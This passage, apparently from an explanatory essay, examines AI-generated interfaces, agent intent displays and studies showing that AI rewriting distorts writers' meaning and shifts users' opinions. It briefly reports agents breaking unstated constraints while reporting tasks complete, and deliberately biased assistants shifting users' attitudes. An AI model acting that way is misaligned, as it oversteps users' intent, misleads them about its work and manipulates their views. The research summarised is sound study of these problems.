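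An interface could also show several outputs side by side. Ten drafts of the letter to Mara would take over six minutes to read in full, but the interface could group sentences that serve the same purpose, so the team leader sees ten openings together, then ten sentences about the deadline. If nine drafts soften the criticism and one states it plainly, he learns that "nicely" has two readings, which he could not have learned from a single draft. But if the system has misunderstood him the same way every time, the drafts will agree, as the wrong programs often did in Richter and Papadakis's tests.

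A table makes some omissions easier to see. If the warehouse report compares four sites by rent, size and flood risk, an empty cell shows that a figure is missing. But the table doesn't show when a whole column is missing, so the team leader still has to think of the buses himself. Tables also leave little room for qualifications. A rent that depends on signing a ten-year lease may appear as a single number and look as firm as the others.

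Diagrams show well how parts relate, but they have to simplify. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT just changed how it works with 'Intelligent UI'*, a reviewer asked ChatGPT how the gears on a seven-speed bicycle work. ChatGPT drew the chain and sprockets with a slider for changing gear, which made the rear sprocket grow or shrink. On a real bicycle with external gears, the chain moves between sprockets of different sizes. The reviewer recognised the simplification and found the explanation excellent. Someone who had never looked closely at a bicycle might understand the gear ratios but get the wrong idea of the mechanism.

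### Screens built for one answer

The bicycle diagram is a *generated interface*, a screen with controls, charts or other interactive parts that the AI system builds for a particular answer. In another test, the reviewer asked ChatGPT how much a 55-year-old putting away £500 a month could save for retirement. ChatGPT built a calculator in which the reviewer could change the retirement age, monthly savings and assumed growth.

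The question didn't mention a retirement age or a rate of growth, so a written answer would have had to assume both. Someone who retires at 67 would have about £87,000 with annual growth of 3%, £98,000 with 5% and £112,000 with 7%. The calculator shows these assumptions and lets the user correct them without typing another message, so it serves as both an answer and a way to complete the request.

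*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's version, a research system that writes new code for each answer. The model receives the user's prompt with a long set of instructions, which ran to about 3,000 words in an early prototype. In that prototype, the model first plans the page and searches the web for facts. It then lists about a dozen possible features, drops the weak or unverified ones, and writes a complete web page. A server supplies pictures from an image search or an image generator. Small programs correct common faults in the code before the user's browser displays the page.

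This method can produce almost anything a browser can display, from a timeline to a simulation of an ant colony, but it often takes a minute or two. An average reader could finish a 476-word written answer in two minutes. Showing the page while the model is still writing it cuts the wait by about half. Some pages also have errors. With the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29% of the outputs for one set of prompts had them, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3, although Leviathan and colleagues say errors still occur occasionally. They describe these as faults in the page's code, so the figures don't measure whether its contents are true.

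OpenAI used a different method for Intelligent UI, which it launched in ChatGPT on October 7, 2026. Its engineers built a library of ready-made components, which the model chooses and arranges. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Smarter And Interactive With An Intelligent UI* (2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI explaining that a compiler processes the interface while the model is generating it, so parts of the screen appear before the answer is complete. The library also gives different answers a similar look, so users don't have to learn new buttons each time. Reviewers have used the feature to make a room planner and copies of old arcade games, so either the components are very flexible or the model also writes some code.

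A third method separates the AI system from the application that displays its answer. Google's *A2UI v0.9* (2026) is a standard for this. It works roughly as follows:

1. The application's developers supply a catalogue of the components they already use, such as text fields, date pickers and buttons.
2. A software kit turns the catalogue into instructions for the agent's model.
3. The model replies with a description in JSON of the components it wants and what they should contain.
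4. The kit checks the description against the catalogue and repairs malformed parts.
5. The application draws the components in its own style as the description arrives.

For the letter to Mara, an agent might describe a text field containing the draft, a date field set to Friday and a button marked "Send". A2UI also lets the application send the user's changes back to the agent, so if the team leader moves the date to Monday, the agent could correct the draft. The check in the fourth step covers only the form of the description, so a date field with the wrong date would pass.

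| | Google's generative UI | Intelligent UI | A2UI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | Code for a new page or tool | An arrangement of components from OpenAI's library | A description of components from the application's catalogue |
| What displays it | The browser | ChatGPT, through a compiler | The application |
| Main advantage | Few limits on what it can show | A familiar look and a gradual display | The agent works with the application's existing design |
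| Main cost | Long waits and possible faults in the code | Dependence on what the library offers | Nothing outside the catalogue can appear |

Google and OpenAI now offer generated interfaces to very large audiences. According to Search Engine Journal (2026), Google first added them to AI Mode, the chat-style part of its search engine, in November 2025. By August 19, 2026, they were available there worldwide in English and had begun to appear in the AI summaries above ordinary search results. OpenAI started with most of its paid plans and added the free plan a day later. AI Mode has over a billion monthly users and ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, but neither company has disclosed how many of them see a generated interface.

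### What raters preferred

Leviathan and colleagues compared their generated pages with four alternatives. One was an answer from the same kind of model in Markdown, with the headings, lists and tables that chatbots normally use. The others were an unformatted text answer, the top Google result for the prompt, and a web page that a freelance developer had made for it. The freelancers spent three to five hours on each page and charged $100 to $130 for it.

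The first set of prompts came from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. The researchers drew 100 at random and removed eight. They wrote the second set of 100 themselves, and most of these were requests for information. Two people rated each pair of results, choosing one or declaring a tie.

| Generated page compared with | LMArena: generated page preferred | LMArena: alternative preferred | Information: generated page preferred | Information: alternative preferred |
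|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown answer | 82.8% | 13.9% | 90.5% | 6.5% |
| Unformatted text | 97.0% | 3.0% | 95.5% | 3.5% |
| Top Google result | 90.0% | 6.7% | 73.5% | 19.0% |
| Freelancer's page | 35.3% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 55.5% |

The paper's abstract describes the generated pages as at least comparable to the freelance experts' in 50% of cases. That figure includes ties and applies to the LMArena prompts; the corresponding figure for the information prompts is 44.5%. Google also declined to answer any of the freelancers' questions, which is an unusual restriction. A developer who got the prompt "Which phone is the best?" could not ask what the phone was for, so the comparison leaves out one of the main advantages of hiring a person.

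The preference for generated pages over Markdown is large enough that it probably reflects something real, but it is less clear what. Raters saw finished pages, so the wait of a minute or two didn't lower their ratings. They also preferred the top Google result to the Markdown answer, by 52.2% to 44.4% for the LMArena prompts and by 60.0% to 36.0% for the information prompts. Some of the generated pages' lead may therefore come from a general liking for designed web pages with pictures.

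The raters had not written the LMArena prompts, so they could only guess what the original users wanted, and they didn't have to use the results. Choosing the page on fractals shows that a rater liked it, but to test comprehension, researchers would have to ask the rater afterwards what a fractal is. To test how well people check answers, researchers could plant the same errors in a text answer and a generated page, then measure how many errors people find in each and how long they take. One of the information prompts was "is 897 prime?". It is not, because 897 is 3 × 299, and it is hard to see how an interactive page would help anyone find that faster.

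*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), an academic project, used broader ratings. Human annotators and a language model, Claude 3.7, judged the functional, interactive and emotional qualities of interfaces. The model's ratings included how efficiently people could complete their task and how easily they could learn the interface. But the model worked from the code and screenshots, so its efficiency score only predicts how users would perform.

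### When a polished screen hides a gap

A generated interface can make an uncertain answer look like a finished product. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now build custom apps for you in seconds*, a reviewer had ChatGPT build a room planner to see whether their furniture would fit and how much floor would be left. They enjoyed dragging the furniture around, but said they had not checked the measurements and wouldn't rely on the planner for a large purchase. Another user might reasonably assume that the measurements were correct because the planner worked smoothly.

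An earlier example dates from April 2025, when ChatGPT began to show products on cards with pictures, prices and retailers. Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Is Already Bungling Product Recommendations* that a journalist from The Verge asked about the Nintendo Switch 2, which was not yet on sale. ChatGPT listed Nintendo's own store among the retailers that sold out quickly, although that store had not started selling the console. It also pointed to an obscure seller that the journalist could not find on Google. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a neat layout can still give a doubtful seller the same prominence as a reliable one.

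Missing information is harder to notice. In Google's published prototype instructions, the developers tell the model to collect its data first, then choose a design that the data can fill completely. They also tell it to remove any feature it can't make work. These are sensible rules for avoiding fake figures and dead buttons. But when the model finds no flood data for the warehouse sites, it may build a page that looks complete and has no place for flood data, whereas a freelancer might have left a box marked "flood risk unknown".

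The retirement calculator could have a similar gap if it ignores inflation. With 5% growth, it would show a total of about £98,000 at age 67, but with inflation at 2.5% a year, that would buy only what £73,000 buys today. The sliders might make the omission harder to notice, because a user who has adjusted several assumptions may think they have dealt with all of them.

A written answer can hide the same assumptions, for example by giving the figure of £98,000 without mentioning inflation or the growth rate. Google's instructions require the model to verify facts by searching, and OpenAI says it evaluated GPT-6's interfaces for completeness during training. It also trained the model to recognise when plain text is enough, and users can ask for fewer visuals. The objection therefore doesn't show that generated interfaces are worse than text overall. They are probably better for the assumptions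 they expose as controls and riskier for the ones they leave out. A simple precaution would be for every generated screen to list briefly, in words, what it assumes and what the system could not find.

### Following an agent's work

An agent that works for an hour gives its user something else to read, namely a record of what it is doing. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, offer a scheme for deciding what such a display should contain. It covers robots and self-driving cars as well as software. An agent can show its current state, its reasoning or what it will do next, and it can do so for a single action, a short sequence or the whole task. Suppose the team leader has asked an agent to write to Mara and send the letter:

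| | Single action | Next few steps | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | Opening Mara's report | Two of four steps complete | No letter sent yet |
| Reasoning | The report should show the main flaw | The draft depends on knowing the flaw | "Rework" means a new conclusion, not a new report |
| What comes next | Save the draft | Check the tone, then add the address | Send the letter at 4 p.m. without further approval |

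Software can easily fill in the top left of this table because each action leaves a record. The right-hand column is more useful for catching a misunderstanding. If the team leader wanted a completely new report, he can see the mistake in the middle row, but "Opening Mara's report" looks the same under either reading of the request.

Showing everything would recreate the original problem. An agent that takes 200 actions and describes each in 12 words produces a 2,400-word log, which takes ten minutes to read. Li and colleagues recommend showing reasoning and future steps while the agent is planning or uncertain, and keeping messages brief while it carries out the plan, especially when time is short. They also suggest less detail for people who know the task well. This advice suits a factory robot, but an office agent sends letters while carrying out the plan, which is when the team leader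 most needs to know what it will do next. An office agent can usually wait while he reads, unlike a moving car.

The scheme is conceptual, so it doesn't establish how often users notice when an agent departs from their intent. Li and colleagues describe how researchers could measure this by asking people what the system is trying to do and what they expect it to do next. The team leader might watch the display for an hour and feel well informed, yet not know that the agent will send the letter without asking him. Asking him what the agent will do next would reveal this gap, which a satisfaction survey would miss.

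Completing a task is also poor evidence that the agent kept to the user's conditions. In AM-Bench, agents usually completed the task even when they broke a constraint that the request had left out. A "task complete" message would have been accurate in most of those runs, but the user could not have learned from it that the agent had broken a constraint.

An agent can flag its own departures from a request only if it recognises them. If it has misread the request, it will describe the wrong action as part of the plan. It is safer to have ordinary software detect kinds of action that the user has chosen beforehand, such as sending a message, spending money or deleting a file. If the mail program always stops and shows the recipient and the full text, the team leader sees the letter before Mara does, even when the agent has classed the job as routine. He can check the 150 words in less than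 a minute.

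## The trade-off between less misunderstanding and more nuance

Buttons, templates and automatic completion make misunderstanding rarer partly by reducing the number of different things a person can say. This also reduces nuance, the fine distinctions in a person's meaning that a channel can carry. A tool that offers only "firm" and "gentle" will rarely mistake one for the other, but its user can't ask for anything in between.

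Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that Claude Shannon founded, deals with this kind of trade-off. When a sender has too few bits to describe something exactly, the receiver gets an approximation. The theory gives the smallest average error that any scheme can achieve with a given number of bits. Someone first has to define error by deciding which differences matter and by how much, and the best scheme depends on that decision.

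### Eight tones and four buttons

Suppose a letter to Mara can have eight tones, from 1 (harshest) to 8 (gentlest), and that users are equally likely to want each of them. Picking out one tone takes three bits. A tool that knows nothing about the user can do no better than write every letter halfway between tones 4 and 5, which misses by two steps on average. Two buttons, or one bit, reduce the average error to one step. Four buttons reduce it to half a step, and eight remove it. (Schemes that encode many messages together can do slightly better, but nobody writes letters that way.)

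With four buttons, each button stands for the midpoint of two neighbouring tones, so every user gets a tone half a step away from the one they wanted. For example, someone who wants tone 3 or tone 4 presses the second button and gets 3.5.

If a text box replaces the buttons, users can describe all eight tones, but the system interprets them correctly only half the time and is off by one step the rest of the time. The average error is again half a step.

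| How errors count | Four buttons | Text box |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps off | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the squared steps, which penalises big misses more | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Share of users who don't get their exact tone | 100% | 50% |

So the same two tools can be equally good, or either can be twice as good as the other. If half a step makes no difference to the team leader, he should use the buttons, because he knows what he will get. But if criticism of the report turns into criticism of Mara somewhere between tones 4 and 3, he can't use the buttons to choose between them, because they treat those two tones as one.

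He can also try again with the text box. If he notices the miss and the odds stay the same, he has a 75% chance of getting his exact tone within two attempts, whereas pressing the same button again still gives him 3.5. If the buttons were moved to tones 1, 3, 5 and 7, half the users would get their exact tone and the average error would still be half a step, but the same users would miss every time, much as a default always fails the same minority.

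### What fields, completion, polishing and summaries remove

Suppose the team leader writes, "I approved this recommendation myself, so I may be missing something, but it doesn't follow from the figures." The invented results below illustrate how four common operations might treat this sentence.

| Operation | Possible result | What it tends to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | "Main problem: recommendation doesn't follow from figures" | Whatever has no field, here his share of the blame |
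| Automatic completion | "I approved this recommendation based on the data we had" | Unusual continuations, here the admission of doubt |
| Polishing | "The figures do not support the recommendation." | Signs of who is speaking and how sure they are |
| Summarising | "The recommendation needs work." | Reasons, exceptions and exact details |

A filled-in form or a summary looks incomplete, so a reader may think to ask for more. Completion and polishing produce whole, fluent sentences, which makes it harder to notice that meaning has been lost.

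### Does every rewrite lose something?

In *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text*, a policy for engineers at the company Clay, Sophie Alpert (2026) argues that every rewrite changes what a text means. She reasons that the writer has the most detailed idea of what they want to say, so a rewriter with a less detailed idea will lose some of it. Engineers may still use AI to brainstorm, draft and proofread, but they must stand behind every sentence. They can't answer "the AI wrote it" when a colleague asks what a line means.

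Taken literally, the claim is true but weak. Changing "Hello Mara" to "Dear Mara" alters the text, but the team leader doesn't care. A change is a loss only if it affects something someone cares about, so the claim needs evidence that AI rewriting changes things that matter to writers.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared how students and AI models revised the same 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after an expert had commented on each one. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. To measure changes in meaning, they used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar content.

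The students' revisions shifted their essays a little, in many directions. The models shifted them further and mostly in the same direction, even when asked to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. When asked for minimal edits, they still cut pronoun use by 31% to 56%. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". This reversed the comparison, so it contradicted the student's conclusion instead of supporting it.

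The program's numbers reflect style as well as content, so a large shift doesn't prove that an argument has changed. The models were told to correct only grammar, but they also received the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence. These mixed instructions probably don't fully explain the changes, because emotional wording changed even more without the comments. The models were also among the smaller commercial ones, and larger models may be better at leaving the content alone when told to.

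### What readers infer about the writer

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured changes in what readers take from a text. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these three, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them.

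On scales from 0 to 100, AI assistance made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Their paragraphs seemed 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. Readers were also more likely to think that the writers were well educated and native speakers of English. The size of the change depended on how much the model had to work with:

| What the model received | Average change across 20 ratings, in points |
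|---|---|
| Only the agreement rating | 10.5 |
| The list of reasons | 10.2 |
| The full paragraph, to "improve" | 6.0 |
| The full paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

Giving the model the full text roughly halved the distortion but didn't remove it. That is good evidence for a modest version of Alpert's claim.

The participants mostly accepted the changes. They edited 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. But when the researchers asked how acceptable various distortions would be, seeming more extreme scored 35 out of 100, compared with 80.8 for seeming clearer.

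The AI did not necessarily misrepresent all these people, because the study compares its paragraphs with what they wrote, which may differ from what they meant. When writers preferred the AI version, 52.1% of the time they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. If someone holds a firm view but writes hesitantly, a more confident AI version may represent them better. We can't tell from the ratings whether a change corrected the paragraph in this way or distorted the writer's view.

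Readers also responded well to the changes. In another experiment, 802 readers each decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a writer, who might return some of it. They entrusted 2.49 pence more to AI-assisted writers than to unassisted ones when the AI had changed readers' impressions a lot, but only 0.58 pence more when it had changed them a little. Among another 7,996 readers, AI paragraphs were more persuasive than human ones only when the distortion was high. A writer who wants to persuade readers therefore has little reason to object to the distortion.

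### Passing a message through several systems

A text may go through more than one rewrite. The team leader might have one assistant expand his note into a letter, and Mara might have another condense the letter into a note. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested chains like this, mainly with repeated translation, and found that longer chains often distorted the text more. Restrictive prompts and a lower temperature (the setting that controls how much a model varies its wording) reduced the distortion.

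In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either original texts or versions that AI had rewritten 100 times in succession. Readers found the rewritten versions more polished and credible, but these conveyed facts less well, offered fewer perspectives and had less emotional effect. Ordinary messages aren't rewritten 100 times, so the experiment is little help in estimating how much they would lose. It does suggest that how good a text seems to readers is a poor guide to what it has lost.

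In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025) want to replace the cycle of expanding and condensing with a go-between called LAAC ("LLM as a Communicator"). One agent interviews the sender, another turns the interview into a structured record, and a third answers the recipient's questions from that record. With LAAC, Mara could ask what is wrong with her report without reading a letter.

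In a preliminary test, experts gave interviews as if they had written five published computer science papers. The record captured the abstracts and main contributions with about 85% to 90% accuracy, but detailed methods and statistics with only 60% to 70%. For example, a result of 94.3% could become "high accuracy". When the second agent processed the same interview ten times, one limitation of the research appeared in only seven of the records.

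The researchers then asked the third agent 50 questions. It answered 82% correctly when the record contained the answer. If the record captures 65% of details and the agent handles those as well as everything else, only about 53% of details reach the recipient correctly (0.65 × 0.82). When the record contained no answer, the agent made one up 31% of the time. If Mara asked whether her job was at risk, which the team leader never mentioned, her chance of getting an invented answer might be nearly one in three. The test is far too small to give reliable percentages, but it shows that a go-between can lose information both when it records a message and when it answers questions about it.

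### Writing that becomes more alike

If a model fills gaps with what is usual, its users' writing should become more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. About half received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

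The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. Most Indian participants ignored these, but the suggestions still changed how they wrote about their own culture. One participant writing without AI described Diwali through the worship of the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and the honouring of cows. Another, writing with AI, described lights, sweets, family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth", which are accurate details, but most would fit almost any festival.

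Average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, on a scale where identical texts score 1. A program that guessed the writer's country from the leave emails was right 82.9% of the time when people wrote without AI and 60% when they wrote with it. The Indian texts moved towards natural American writing more than the reverse, though both effects were small. There was little evidence that people changed their choice of subject. Christmas, for example, appeared in three of 24 Indian festival essays without AI and five of 36 with it. The similarity tests compare every Indian text with every American one, so each text counts many times. This makes the results less certain than their significance levels suggest.

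Röttger and colleagues found a similar narrowing. AI assistance raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident, but by only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. This makes perceived confidence a weaker clue to how sure a writer is.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, with GPT-4o mini available to 55 of them. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who had the model write much of the text than among people without AI. But these participants chose how much to use the model, so people without a strong opinion may have relied on it more. The heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else.

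The pattern may extend to professional judgements. The same researchers compared two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR, one by a person and one that detection software had classified as AI-generated. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility. The AI reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 in the study's results, although its abstract describes the gap as a full point. A reviewer who cares about clarity but lets a model write the review may therefore judge papers by different criteria.

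### When suggestions change what people think

Text suggestions can also change the writer's opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration. Participants wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that favoured one side. Those participants were more likely to support the assistant's view, both in their posts and in a later survey. The effect also appeared in people who spent five minutes writing the required five sentences, so haste doesn't explain it.

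*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) confirmed the effect on attitudes in two experiments with 2,582 people. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also shifted attitudes more than showing people ready-made arguments did.

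Both studies used assistants that the researchers had deliberately biased, so they show what suggestions can do, but an ordinary assistant may well have a weaker effect. To learn how the influence works, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed 1,291 sessions with an opinionated assistant. Many interviewees had stopped asking themselves what they thought and instead asked whether they agreed with the suggestion. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control, since they could reject or edit anything.

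When participants saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were nearly four times as high. In text that participants typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Part of this association could arise because a model suggests text about addiction to someone who is already writing about it. But participants with the critical assistant wrote more about harms, and those with the positive assistant wrote more about benefits, which is harder to explain unless the suggestions had some influence.

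These results bear on any interface that asks people to choose among candidates. A choice reveals a person's intent if they already had an answer, but otherwise it can form the intent. The team leader already has an answer about the flaw in Mara's report, but not about how to protect her standing. If he sees one draft that opens with praise and another that treats the rework as routine, he may choose the routine version, find reasons for it, and from then on want it. If a third draft had opened by admitting that he approved the recommendation himself, he might have chosen that one and felt just as certain.

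Researchers could distinguish intents people already had from newly formed ones by showing different candidates to similar people. Existing intents should stay the same, while new ones should depend on the candidates. Forming an intent this way is often useful, and a colleague's suggestion can also prompt it. But the team leader may believe he chose freely when the system determined which possibilities he considered.

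### The case for friction

Some of the effort of writing may be worth keeping if ready-made text can take the place of thinking. Alpert says "Writing is thinking", and argues that writers learn about their subject by deciding what to emphasise. She describes documents such as technical specifications and incident reviews as a "proof of thought". An engineer who has a model write a specification may miss problems they would have found by writing it themselves.

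The same could be true of a prompt. If the team leader tried to write down how the letter should treat Mara's standing, he would discover that he doesn't know. The 1,291 sessions offer some indirect support. The median writer with an assistant took about a quarter of the essay from its suggestions but spent only about 10% less time writing. Bhat and colleagues infer that reading and judging suggestions replaced some of the thinking. Alpert reports no measurements, and these studies didn't test whether people who word their own requests come to know better what they want. Answering questions may help people work that out just as well with less effort, as it seemed to for those whom GPT-4 asked about their preferences.

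Some people also face more friction than others. People who write with difficulty or in a second language spend much of their effort on spelling, grammar and finding words, which reveals little about what they want. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, Indian participants finished their tasks 35% faster with the model's suggestions, and Americans 30% faster. The Indian participants took about half of their text from the model, but also had to correct its suggestions more often than the Americans did. The same may be true for people with dyslexia, but this study can't show it.

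Free text also doesn't carry the same nuance for everyone. If readers misjudge a second-language writer's tone by two steps half the time, the average error is one step, and the four buttons would reduce it to half a step. Banning AI help would preserve the writer's own words, but readers might still misunderstand them.

The better reply to the exclusion objection is to keep the effort where it helps people decide and remove it elsewhere. A system could let the team leader explain the problem aloud or in his first language, and could correct his grammar without comment, but leave him to say what Mara should take from the letter. Bhat and colleagues similarly recommend limiting suggestions at the cursor to moments when the writer's direction is clear, and putting new ideas in a sidebar. They did not test this design.

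### Designs that ease the trade-off

Two further experiments by Röttger and colleagues test most directly how to reduce distortion. In one, 669 writers had to acknowledge a warning before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the versions. Some warnings said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it.

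In the other experiment, with 769 writers, the researchers tried to change the model's output, first by adding an instruction to preserve the writer's stance and then by *reranking*, in which the model writes several paragraphs and the system picks one. Two programs trained on the earlier ratings predicted how extreme readers would find each paragraph and the writer's own, and the system chose the paragraph that best matched the writer's in predicted extremeness.

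Reranking reduced the distortion by more than half, but it also removed about a quarter of the gains in clarity and confidence, and fewer writers preferred the result. Readers tend to see confident, clear writing as more extreme, so it is hard to make writing seem less extreme without also making it seem less confident and clear.

| Design | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Röttger and colleagues | No reliable change in behaviour |
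| Instruction to preserve the stance | Röttger and colleagues | Exaggeration fell from 7.4 to 6.2 points, possibly by chance |
| Reranking | Röttger and colleagues | Exaggeration fell from 7.4 to 3.4 points, but preference for the AI text fell from 58.9% to 48.8% |
| Links from a structured record to the original words | Proposed by Rafi and colleagues | Not tested |
| Alternatives that show how each would change the text | Proposed by Bhat and colleagues | Not tested |

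Rafi and colleagues suggest linking each entry in LAAC's record to the interview statement it came from. Mara could then open "recommendation needs revision" and read the team leader's own sentence, including his doubt. She would spend extra time only if she wanted the detail. When a long document is generated from a short prompt, Alpert suggests simply sending the prompt instead.

Keeping the original words is probably safer for people than for models. Laban and Hayashi found that models did worse when the old conversation stayed in the prompt above a complete list of requirements. A system might therefore work from the structured version and consult the original only when something is in doubt.

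Keeping several interpretations open would preserve distinctions that a single answer removes. Reranking generates several drafts but shows the writer only one. An interface could instead show the draft closest to the writer's stance beside the clearest one, and let the writer decide how much exaggeration to accept for clarity. The writer would have to read more, and the choice may influence what they want, so this makes most sense for the few sentences where the drafts really differ.

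Marking what the system added could also help because, unlike a general warning, it points to particular words. If the team leader saw "without question" highlighted in his letter, he could delete it without remembering that AI tends to sound confident. Agarwal and colleagues already calculated, character by character, how much of each final text came from accepted suggestions. A writing program could keep the same record and show it to the writer or the reader.

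Such a record shows who supplied the words, but not who supplied the idea. In the sessions Bhat and colleagues analysed, suggested topics were more common even in text that people typed themselves. If the team leader rejects a draft that calls the rework routine, then types "this is just a normal round of revision" an hour later, the record would credit him with every word, even though the idea may have come from the draft.
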